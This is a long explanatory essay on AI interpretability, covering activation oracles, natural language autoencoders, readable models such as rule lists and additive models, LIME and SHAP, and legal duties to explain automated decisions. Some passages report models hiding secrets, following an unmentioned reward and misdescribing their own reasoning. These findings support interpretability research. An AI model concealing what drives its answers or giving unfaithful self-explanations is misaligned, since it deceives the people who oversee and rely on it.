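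The hardest test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, though, the oracle did worse than a method that starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it, which requires no access to activations.

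An oracle is itself a trained network, and its answers also need checking. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs often guesses wrongly and doesn't express uncertainty. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking for 20 answers and treating their agreement as a measure of confidence partly remedies this for free-text answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, so it can score well without reading anything else in the activation.

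A natural language autoencoder is a newer kind of reader that doesn't need examples with known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns to rebuild activations, but it does so from a short English description. One model writes the description, and another rebuilds the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

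The descriptions have helped solve puzzles. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

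The same descriptions often contain false details about the text the model is reading, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and for claims that recur across several tokens, and confirming important findings with other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training test itself. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but if a model is computing the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase indicates Texas's role in the calculation. A reconstructor that needs only "Texas" could work equally well from either phrase. It could also work from a description that identifies the activation correctly but misstates its role.

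One experiment partly addresses this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, rebuilt the activation from it, and added the difference to the model's own activations, which made odd answers much more common. They conclude that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state influenced the choice, but reply that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. This seems right, because the intervention supports the claim that the reward mattered but nobody tested whether the state was a belief.

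In November, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether such descriptions reveal the influence of a hint (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They showed a small Qwen model 30 questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. A judge who saw only the description had to decide whether the square had caused the model's mistake. Extra training that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate about the text, but neither this nor the other improvements clearly helped the judge spot the hint's influence. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

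*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports that suggestion. In the study, a predictor had to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause for only 0.6% of the claims. They usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether one had led to the other.

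### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons that didn't produce their choices. Psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain their judgements using context and general beliefs about how such decisions are made. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld summarise, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one before asking participants to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

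The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished between reporting what one is attending to during a task, which can be reliable, and explaining why one did something, which requires inference. Language models show a similar split. Opus 4.1 can sometimes name an injected concept, but Haiku described a method of addition it hadn't used. The comparison is limited because models, unlike people, learned to give reasons by predicting the next word of people's explanations.

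### When a self-report is evidence

The main argument for using self-reports is that they help predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model used the explanation to predict how the first would answer a related question. In an example about heart disease, the related question might change the patient's details slightly. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. The paper also reports signs of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model's explanations contained information about its behaviour that an outside observer didn't have.

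Such predictions are useful to a lender and fairly easy to check, as with the debts of 17. If a model's predictions are usually right, people can use them to find changes worth testing without examining the network's internals.

But no number of correct predictions can settle a claim about the process. Haiku's description of carrying the 1 would have passed a test on thousands of sums. Researchers found the mistake because they had traced the calculation separately. The researchers in the other experiments also had independent records: Johansson's team knew which face each participant had chosen, Lindsey knew which concept was in the activations, and Young had each model's answer without the hint. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot for its reasons has no such record.

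We rely on witnesses and instruments in cases we can't check once they have proved reliable in cases we can. Similarly, if a model correctly reported 95% of planted hints and concepts, it would be reasonable to give some weight to its reports about influences nobody had planted. The figures so far are well below that and vary widely with the prompt, the kind of hint and the grading. Even a model that reached 95% might be unreliable about other influences. A planted hint is one clear cause, whereas an ordinary refusal may depend on thousands of small ones, and a short answer in English would have to leave most of them out even if the model could detect them all.

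## What would make a model intelligible

A lender could use a model that people can read instead of relying on a model's generated explanations of itself. Writers have proposed several definitions of a readable model, and a model can meet one but not another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three properties that people often treat as one under the name "transparency".

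### Lipton's three standards

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. Whether a model is simulatable also depends on whether the person has to take in all of it or only the calculations for one case. The tree with a million endpoints is too large to take in whole, but a person can follow one case because each applicant answers only 20 questions.

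A model is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a question in a decision tree might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, each weight shows how strongly one input is associated with the result.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with unseen data, but nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning's training methods will work on a new problem. Lipton adds that people meet none of the three standards.

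### Models a person can grasp at once or in steps

The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, starts from simulatability but renames it. He calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if only piece by piece. This sense of "intelligible" is narrower than the usual one. A long list of rules might be intelligible without being fathomable. Every model is at least "tractable", since a computer can work through it exactly, but tractability alone doesn't explain a model's decisions.

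Zerilli ties these terms to linearity. A linear model with few inputs is fathomable, one with many inputs is intelligible but not fathomable, and a deep network is neither. Søgaard, who traced inference-opacity to size, objects with a counterexample. A small model estimates the probability that a borrower will repay, then reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This model is not linear, because its answer changes from "confident" to "not confident" and back as the probability rises. By Zerilli's test it is neither fathomable nor intelligible, though anyone can follow it.

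Zerilli's own classification has a similar problem, because it counts random forests, which combine many decision trees, as intelligible although they aren't linear. The linearity test is still useful, because each weight in a linear model has the same effect for every applicant, so a reader can study each weight separately. But Søgaard's example shows that a model can be readable without being linear.

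Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, instead call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Anyone who can simulate a model can predict the effect of a change by calculating the output before and after it. But people can also predict the effects of changes in some models they can't simulate. If a linear model grades film reviews by thousands of words, a reader needs only one weight to see what deleting the word "dull" would do.

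### Four models compared

The standards give different results for four models: the eight-weight loan network, a short decision tree that learned the loan program's two tests from old records, a linear model with 10,000 inputs per applicant, and a large language model.

| Standard | Loan network | Short decision tree | Linear model, 10,000 inputs | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
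| Decomposable | In part | Yes | Yes, if each input has a clear meaning | In small part |
| Algorithmically transparent | No | Yes | Yes, with enough varied records | No |
| Fathomable | Yes, but not linear | Yes, but not linear | No | No |
| Intelligible in Zerilli's sense | Yes, but not linear | Yes, but not linear | Yes | No |
| Effects of changes predictable | Yes, after some algebra | Yes | Yes | Seldom |

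A clerk with a calculator can work through the loan network in about a minute, but the names for its two hidden units are guesses, and its weights depend on the order of the records in training. The large linear model would take a clerk nearly 14 hours per applicant at five seconds per multiplication, but each weight has a plain meaning and training has a single solution. A lender who wants staff to check decisions by hand would do better with the network, while one who has to defend each factor separately would do better with the linear model. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

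Suppose the lender buys its data from a company that labels the inputs V1, V2 and so on, without explaining them. The short tree might then refuse anyone whose V7 is below 0.31. It fails decomposability. A clerk can still work through it, repeat its training and predict that a V7 of 0.32 would lead to approval, so it formally passes the other tests. But passing them is of little use if nobody understands the inputs, because nobody can tell whether the refusal is sensible and the applicant doesn't know what to change.

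Designers often combine or transform inputs to make a simple model more accurate. Lipton notes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which can work with nearly raw data. These engineered inputs are harder to understand, even though the linear model's weights are easier to read.

Even familiar inputs can have misleading weights. Lipton points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people have had the vaccine, and 10% of them catch flu, compared with 20% of the other 200. Among 1,000 young people, 200 have had it, and 1% of them catch flu, compared with 2% of the rest. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups. But if we ignore age, 8.2% of vaccinated people catch flu and only 5.6% of unvaccinated people do, because most of the vaccinated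 are old. A model without age would give vaccination a weight that looks easy to understand but has the wrong sign.

### Rule lists and additive models

Researchers have designed learning methods that produce readable models from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

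```
if age 18–20 and male:                        predict arrest
else if age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences:     predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:           predict arrest
else:                                         predict no arrest
```

A program called CORELS learned this list of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found this one in under a minute.

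The list was about as accurate on those records as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, about 73% would. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts didn't need a long secret formula, but it isn't evidence that a rule list can match a deep network.

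Reading a model can also lead people to dispute it. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats a 19-year-old man differently from a woman of the same age with the same record, so a judge could notice this and object without an expert's help.

Additive models allow more detail. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

```
score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(temperature) + f3(asthma) + …
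                 + g1(age, cancer) + …
```

Training determines the shape of each curve, such as f1, which a reader can view as a graph. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as g1, which a reader can view as a coloured map. In a model of pneumonia deaths, for example, the age curve contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those over 85. That difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, whatever the patient's temperature, unless the model includes a pair term for age and temperature.

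### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model has a history that began in the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

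Another program in the project learned readable rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home patients who needed that care to survive.

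The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input and training again, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually prompt treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them change the asthma weight by hand.

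Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model and records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The earlier study hadn't noticed the last two, which the team suspected had the same explanation as asthma. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the team to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated these rates as normal and entered them as zero.

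An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. But no one can tell from the records how high the line should go, because they include few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. Weld and Bansal suggest adding an input for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist and training the model again. The weight for asthma might then match what doctors expect.

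The readable model helped because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But its graphs also showed predicted risk jumping at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess why, suggesting perhaps retirement for the first jump and less vigorous treatment for the second. So a reader can find a pattern in such a model and still not know whether it is a mistake.

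The same team also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and viewing each term's graph for one minute would take 74 hours. For three patients, the team showed the six terms that raised each one's risk most. The model is decomposable but not simulatable. Its designers still call it intelligible, partly because fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient.

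### Whether readable models are less accurate

On structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age, income and past defaults, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once somebody has prepared the inputs properly. At least for such data, Rudin rejects as a myth the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate.

Rudin also argues that being able to read a model can make it more accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the learning methods differed by at most 1% when they used the same fixed data. Reading the results let the team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions. This improved the predictions much more than the choice of method did, but comparisons on fixed data don't measure this benefit.

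In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues give another reason to expect simple models to be accurate. For many tables of data, many different models are almost equally accurate, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. They concede that making a model extremely small nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat.

Caruana and colleagues' results fit this argument. On the pneumonia records, their additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Their table doesn't include the 1990s neural network, but it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records, so it would have been roughly level with the additive model. On the hospital returns, the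 additive model and the boosted trees both reached 0.783, while logistic regression reached 0.752. Using a readable model for the hospital returns therefore sacrificed almost no predictive performance, provided the team was willing to use thousands of curves.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, a kind of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas did best, while plain linear models came near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, most methods' scores overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. The study didn't include any opaque models, so it can't show whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. It does suggest that insisting on the simplest kind of readable model can reduce accuracy. Billa and colleagues also cite a narrower comparison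 by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between readability and accuracy.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the result depends on many inputs in combination. An extreme example is a form with three yes-or-no questions that should be approved only if the number of yeses is odd. If every set of answers is equally common, knowing any two answers leaves the chance of approval at one half, so curves and pair terms are useless. A decision tree with eight endpoints gets every case right and is still readable. The same paper notes that boosted trees generally do better than deep networks on tables, so a lender who rejects deep learning may lose no accuracy.

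*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand, then more than 15 years old, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data. Losing the remaining predictive power, though less than 10%, could be serious for a hospital even if it would be trivial for an advertiser. The paper sensibly recommends starting with a simple model, making it more complex gradually and measuring the improvement at each step.

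### Images and language

Rudin's argument depends on each input meaning something by itself, and a single pixel doesn't. A rule list about three pixels would be short but useless for recognising a tumour. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text, and say that interpretability has to mean something different for such data. They recommend, for example, networks that compare a new image with earlier cases, and report that such designs lose no accuracy even on difficult image tests.

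A network of this kind might show the user that it classified a bird by matching its wing to a wing in a training picture. But ordinary layers of hidden units still calculate how similar the two wings are, and those layers are no easier to read than before. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models that people can follow completely from those they can follow only in part, and the bird classifier is of the second kind.

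A readable language model also has to produce text. A linear model can grade a film review by counting words, although it will misjudge "not good" unless somebody adds that phrase as an input. It can't answer a question or write a program. The most direct attempt to make a more capable language model readable came from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. Each hidden unit therefore has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

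The models learned to predict Python code. To see how, the researchers took 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit and left the rest of the network in place, performance on that task became much worse.

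One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections, and it works much as a programmer's code might. Near the start of the network, one unit becomes active at any quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

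Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

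These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, but hope they can reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The team also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits the team studied closely, and those circuits were chosen because they looked simple.

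*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. This brings the models closer to decomposability. They are still much too large for anyone to simulate, and sparsity doesn't make the training procedure easier to understand. So for language, unlike for tabular data, there is strong evidence that making a model readable currently greatly reduces its capability.

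### Explaining a model with a simpler one

Where no readable model performs well enough, people often keep the opaque one and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. LIME, a widely used method, explains the output for a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

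Suppose we apply LIME to the loan network for the applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, whose score was 11.2. If the altered copies all stay within 0.5 of the applicant's income and debts, h2 is zero for all of them, and LIME can recover the exact formula that applies when only h1 is active, 0.56·income − 0.77·debt − 3.5.

The applicant correctly learns that an extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.77 points. But anyone who uses the formula to calculate how much debt the lender would accept will get 24.5 instead of about 16.7, because each extra thousand lowers the score by 1.85 points once h2 is active. With a wider range of copies, LIME would typically give a figure between 0.77 and 1.85. The answer therefore depends on the range chosen, which the applicant probably never sees.

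SHAP, another common method, divides the score among the inputs by comparing the applicant with a reference case. If the reference is the applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 12, who scored −0.5, changing the income first adds 9.2 points and then changing the debts adds 2.5. In the other order, the debts add 3.7 and the income adds 8. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 8.6 points to income and 3.1 to debts, which sum to the difference of 11.7. These figures are correct for that reference case, but another reference would give different ones. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many reference cases, which someone has to choose.

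Rudin objects to such methods in principle, writing that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way to know. The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for a single case, since LIME's formula above was exactly right close to the applicant. The argument is stronger against explanations of a whole model. The one-line rule perfectly explains the loan network's decisions because it reproduces all of them, which gives the lender good reason to use the rule instead of the network.

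An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still name the wrong causes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Its scores don't appear to vary linearly with age, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could have a weight in a linear formula merely because it compensates for the formula's poor fit. Rudin would call such formulas summaries of predictions, not explanations. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats the warning for LIME and SHAP, and favours readable models for high-stakes decisions based on tabular data.

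Zerilli replies that people accept incomplete explanations from one another all the time. If a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, not for an account of what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli thinks a brief explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it gives reasons and lets people predict further decisions. The philosopher Will Fleisher makes the related and supporting point in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that idealised scientific models provide genuine understanding even though they misrepresent their subjects.

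The reply succeeds for some purposes. An applicant who wants to know whether slightly lower debts would help gets a correct answer from LIME, and the lender can confirm it by running the network again. The reply is much weaker for accusations of discrimination. Zerilli imagines a tool that links Hispanic heritage with criminality and says that knowing this would be enough to challenge its score in law. But as the dispute over COMPAS shows, an explanation could predict the scores well and mention heritage even if the tool had never received that information. The scores might still be unfair to Hispanic people, but the challenge would have to rest on the pattern of results and not on what the tool had used.

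The comparison with science also has a limit. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what the calculation leaves out and roughly when that will matter. An applicant who reads that each thousand of debt takes off 0.77 points has no such warning, unless the lender also discloses that the figure holds only until debts reach about 11 thousand.

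## What a requirement of explicability demands, and the arguments over it

A lender could respond to a demand for explanation by switching to a readable model, by fitting a LIME formula to its network, or by telling each applicant which thresholds mattered. Which response is enough depends on how the demand is worded. The best-known wording is the principle of explicability, from *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), by Floridi, Cowls and colleagues. They compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all, with the four commonly used in bioethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly). The four covered much of what was in the six sets, but every set also included principles that people should understand AI's decisions and hold someone to account for them, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility".

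Floridi and colleagues made explicability a fifth principle, covering both intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They argue that the other four principles depend on it, because people can't tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing, and can't sensibly hand it a decision without knowing how it would act in their place.

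Some bioethicists object that explicability is not a principle in its own right because it only serves four others. Frank Ursin and colleagues, writing about radiology, argue that doctors' duties to avoid harm and obtain informed consent already require them to explain. They may be right, but this makes little practical difference, because doctors would have a duty to explain either way.

What the principle demands depends on whether it applies to the model, to single decisions or to the organisation using the model. A rule about the model might forbid a lender to use any network whose workings its staff can't follow, even if no applicant ever complains. A rule about single decisions might require an explanation for every refusal and allow any model that makes this possible. A rule about the organisation might require the lender to name a responsible manager, test the network and hear appeals,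 all of which it could do with a network nobody understands. Floridi and colleagues recommend a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" for individuals and a redress process that makes particular people or organisations accountable. The principle alone doesn't settle how much of this a law should require, or whether the model itself has to be intelligible.

### Rules in Britain, France and the EU

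One of the six sets came from *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a report published in April 2018 by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. Besides setting out general principles, the committee recommended that nobody deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, even if this delays the use of deep neural networks for some purposes. The rule applies to the system itself, so a system could fail before deciding any cases. The recommendation never became law, and it would have been hard to apply. A full record of the loan network's arithmetic would hardly be a satisfactory explanation, and the two thresholds that might satisfy an applicant are far from a full one.

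Two months later, France's Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution, ruled on a law that let public bodies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that self-learning algorithms could revise their own rules, so officials would not know which rules had produced a decision. The Council upheld the law but set conditions. The public body must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People must also be able to appeal, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone.

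The condition that matters most for deep learning requires the public body to control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that no public body may base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

This does not automatically exclude trained networks. The loan network's weights stay fixed after training, so it does not change while handling applications, and a public lender could test and approve each retrained version. But the Council also understood the law to cover algorithms that apply rules and criteria the public body has defined in advance, which is harder to satisfy because nobody defined the network's debt weight of −1.1 beforehand. A public lender could perhaps meet this requirement by formally adopting the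 one-line rule that reproduces the network's decisions (approve if income exceeds about twice the debt plus 6.4). If a network is too large for any such rule, officials could approve only its test results, and it is doubtful that this counts as defining criteria.

The French ruling covers only public bodies, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a private company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked how it had reached this result, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

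An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed much more: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. To check all this, she would also need a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. The regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers had disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble. The judges reasoned that the GDPR also lets people contest such decisions,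 and they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking access. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges ruled this out.

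The right therefore concerns a single decision, and the organisation has the duty to fulfil it. Neither the right nor the duty requires an intelligible model. But the words "actually applied" do require the explanation to be faithful, and the Austrian case shows how easily a company can give an unfaithful one. The applicant could see that "equal weighting" did not fit the refusal only because the company had also sent her a contradictory score. Someone who receives a false but consistent explanation would need a regulator or court to check it against the company's records.

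The EU's AI Act divides the requirement between two articles. Article 13 requires the developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, if an organisation relies on such a system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes judging people's creditworthiness, so a lender's network would fall under both articles.

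Article 13 is a rule about the system, but it falls well short of requiring an intelligible model. A developer might satisfy much of it with instructions that explain what the scores mean, how accurate they are and when they tend to be wrong. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give people the same right. It will probably matter most when a loan officer decides with a network's help, because the right in the Austrian case covers only decisions made solely by automated means.

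Developers do not have to comply with Article 13 yet, because the EU has postponed the main duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). It is unclear whether Article 86 is also postponed. Its original date of 2 August 2026 may still apply because it is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but it relies on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the recent changes are more cosmetic than real and have only given Brussels more time.

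### What a refused applicant would learn

The Court of Justice also suggested that a national court could decide that a company meets the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Suppose the loan network refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 18, whose score is −2.4. The lender could write that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been below about 16.7 with the same income, or if her income had been above about 42.6 with the same debts.

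This explanation is short and true, and she can use it. If she repaid a loan of 3 last month and the lender's records still include it, she knows that correcting them would change the decision. The lender's staff can find both figures without understanding the weights, so a company can pass this test without reducing its model's inference-opacity. If the lender instead sent her the eight weights and the formulas, she would have a complete description of the model, but probably not the explanation the law requires.

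The two thresholds leave a lot out, however. She might conclude that she has to cut her debts by 1.3 or earn 2.6 more, but earning 41 and owing 17 would also be enough. She also can't learn from the thresholds why the lender set its cutoff where it did. She can dispute the lender's facts, but has little basis for disputing its policy.

A lender could also choose which changes to report. Suppose the network also used postcodes, and the applicant would have got the loan with a different one. A letter about income and debts would still be true, but it would omit what she most needed to know. The judgment refers to variation in the personal data "taken into account", which suggests that the lender should consider the postcode. With hundreds of inputs, though, somebody has to decide what goes in the letter, and only someone else who can run the network could discover what that person left out.

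Thresholds may also describe only some consequences of the "principles" a company applied, rather than the principles themselves. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press summary, says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The one-line rule would fit that description better than any pair of thresholds, because the applicant could work out the result for every combination of income and debt. But few networks are small enough to have such a rule.

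### Robbins's catch-22

Some philosophers think the demand is a mistake. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), Robbins starts from the premise that explanations are meant to keep people in control by letting them accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. To do that, people need to know which considerations led to the decision, not just how the mechanism works. Similarly, a parent who asks why one child hit another wants to know the child's reason, not how the child's arm moved.

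Robbins's first complaint is that the principle applies to AI as such, when the need for an explanation depends on whether a decision can cause harm, whoever or whatever makes it. If the same child hits her brother, her father can reasonably demand an explanation, but if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, nothing is wrong. The principle would also discourage harmless uses of AI. A program that plays the board game Go doesn't need to justify its moves, and a bank's fraud detector only blocks a card until the customer confirms the payment.

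This seems right, and the more careful versions of the demand allow for it. Floridi and colleagues' recommendation covers systems that make "socially significant decisions", and the GDPR covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But a rule about decisions still restricts the choice of model. Before it takes any applications, a lender that has to explain every refusal must choose a model that makes explanation possible.

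Robbins's second complaint is more ambitious, since it would make explicable machine learning pointless for the very decisions that call for explanation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation gives people control over a decision only if they can tell whether the considerations it cites are acceptable.
2. They can tell this only if they already know which considerations are acceptable for that kind of decision.
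3. If they know this, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
4. So wherever an explanation would give people control, they do not need machine learning.

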